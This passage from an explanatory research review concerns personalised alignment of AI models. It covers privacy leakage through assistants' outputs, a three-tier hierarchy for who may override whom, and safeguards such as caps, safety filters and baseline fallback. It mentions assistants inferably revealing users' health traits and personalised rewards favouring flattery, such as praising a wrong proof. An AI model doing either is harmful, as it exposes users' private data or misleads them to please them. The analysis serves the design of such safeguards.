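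Privacy is at risk whenever someone other than the user reads the output. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) uses the term "behavioural leakage" for private traits that a personalised system reveals through its behaviour. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *InferPriv*, using assistants that remembered sensitive facts about synthetic users and wrote routine messages for them. An assistant that asks a hotel for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies has more or less disclosed that the user has diabetes.

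When told to protect privacy, three of the five assistants named the sensitive trait in under 1% of cases. But a separate language model could still infer the trait from the replies in 16% to 25% of cases, after Huang and colleagues subtracted lucky guesses. That model had three guesses for each of five replies, so a single reply would reveal less.

The stored weights are sensitive too. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites earlier findings that the numbers a recommender system keeps about its users can leak private attributes. Eight weights carry less information than a full history, but they are still personal data.

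### The case for personalising and the case for limits

Without personalisation, the PersonalLLM user whose choices the shared reward mostly got wrong would get the answers other people prefer. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, point out that fewer than 100 people typically give the feedback that shapes a model, and that they follow guidelines from a few developers. Personalisation could better serve people who write in a dialect, have a disability or hold different values. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) adds that one shared standard works well for factual questions but may not suit a user who wants career advice or help with a social dilemma.

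Kirk and colleagues also list the risks, including dependence on the system, profiling, and the reinforcement of a user's existing biases. Across millions of users, that last risk could become political polarisation. They don't estimate how likely any of this is. Their answer is a hierarchy of three tiers, in which a lower tier can't override a higher one:

1. The law forbids some outputs whatever the user wants, such as incitement to genocide.
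2. Each company sets its own limits on legal content that is harmful or disputed. One might let users align a model with far-left or far-right values, while another permits only centrist positions.
3. Users control the rest, such as reading level and style.

The hierarchy sets out who can override whom, but it doesn't deal well with flattery. Kirk and colleagues let users adjust attributes that pose few risks to others, and a flattering tone mostly harms the user who asked for it. They do recognise that a personalised model won't necessarily give people what they would endorse on reflection.

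Later debate is mostly about the middle tier. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that a non-negotiable floor should come first, and accepts that this would rule out many preferences people hold. *Positive Alignment* (2026) favours standards that suit the assistant's social role over any one person's desires. On that view, an AI tutor shouldn't praise a wrong proof, even if the student enjoys praise.

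*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) raises the difficulty that, under all such schemes, somebody still decides which views are acceptable. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) replies, in effect, that a shared safety policy can't preserve every disagreement indefinitely, so what matters is whether people reach that policy by a legitimate process.

Some of this conflict would disappear if users could make the shared rules stricter for themselves but not looser. *SafeCRS* (2026) argues that uniform safety rules fail people with particular sensitivities, for whom ordinary content may be unsuitable. Stricter personal rules would protect someone who can't bear horror films without affecting other users. They wouldn't help a user who thinks the shared rules are already too strict, so the argument about the middle tier would remain.

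### Safeguards on the deviation

*A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) calls it an open challenge to add safeguards without losing the benefits of personalisation. Four safeguards apply directly to a user's deviation from the population baseline, and the evidence for them is mostly about accuracy.

Penalizing the deviation shrinks it, which keeps a handful of choices from overturning the baseline, as in the earlier example with five comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues tuned such penalties on real people's choices, but for accuracy, not safety. Shrinkage protects against noise but offers little protection against a consistent taste for bad answers, because enough comparisons will overcome any fixed penalty.

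A developer can cap every response's deviation between −c and +c. In the medicine example, a cap of 1 cuts the dangerous answer's deviation from +2.5 to +1, so the careful answer wins by 1.0 to 0.0. Capped deviations can change the baseline's gap between two answers by at most 2c, so they preserve every ranking in which the baseline's lead is larger than 2c. But the cap also restricts harmless tastes, and it can't help when the baseline barely prefers the safe answer.

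LoRe has a built-in partial cap. Each user's reward is a weighted average of the basis rewards, so if every basis reward scores the careful answer higher, every user's reward does too. Weights that can be negative don't guarantee this. However, LoRe's training doesn't ensure that the basis rewards agree on safety, and there seem to be no published safety tests of either this property or an explicit cap.

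*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) suggests an extension, without results, in which safety has a minimum weight that a user's learned preferences can't lower. This may not be enough to stop a dangerous answer from being preferred. If the weight is 0.5 and a dangerous answer scores 2 points lower on safety, it loses only 1 point overall, so a personal bonus of 1.5 would outweigh the loss.

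*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) splits the reward into a part specific to each user and a safety cost that all users share. In one version, users tolerate different amounts of that cost, and the common limit is the highest amount anyone tolerates. If three users tolerate 1, 2 and 10, the limit is 10, so one reckless user could set the limit for everyone.

A stricter approach is to filter answers with a shared safety model, then use the personal reward to rank those that remain. Cai and colleagues suggest this for Meta Reward Modeling but leave it to future work. In ordinary training, Llama 2 used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which shows that the separation is practical but not how well a filter would hold up against a strong personal reward. A filter also lets through any unacceptable answer its safety model fails to recognise, and flattery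 is harder to recognise than instructions for a weapon.

Zhu and colleagues did test this kind of separation for quality. Their reward model writes a critique and gives separate scores for helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness, which the language model uses to revise its answer. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the win rate against GPT-4o rose from 53% under ordinary reinforcement learning to 64%. That gain comes from the critiques, separate scores and revisions combined. The final reward is still a weighted sum, so a high score for personalisation can make up for a less helpful answer.

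**Falling back to the baseline** has the best evidence, at least for accuracy. Keeping the baseline would have avoided the loss of accuracy from fine-tuning for new PersonalLLM users and from adaptation in Eldagla and colleagues' test on Community Alignment. However, GPO did well with 30 comparisons, so how much data is enough depends on the method. Waiting also disadvantages people in the minority, who get the majority's answers until they have supplied enough data.

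A system could decide when to fall back based on the question as well as the amount of data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, leaving out a user's profile when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement. This would include the question about stopping a medicine.
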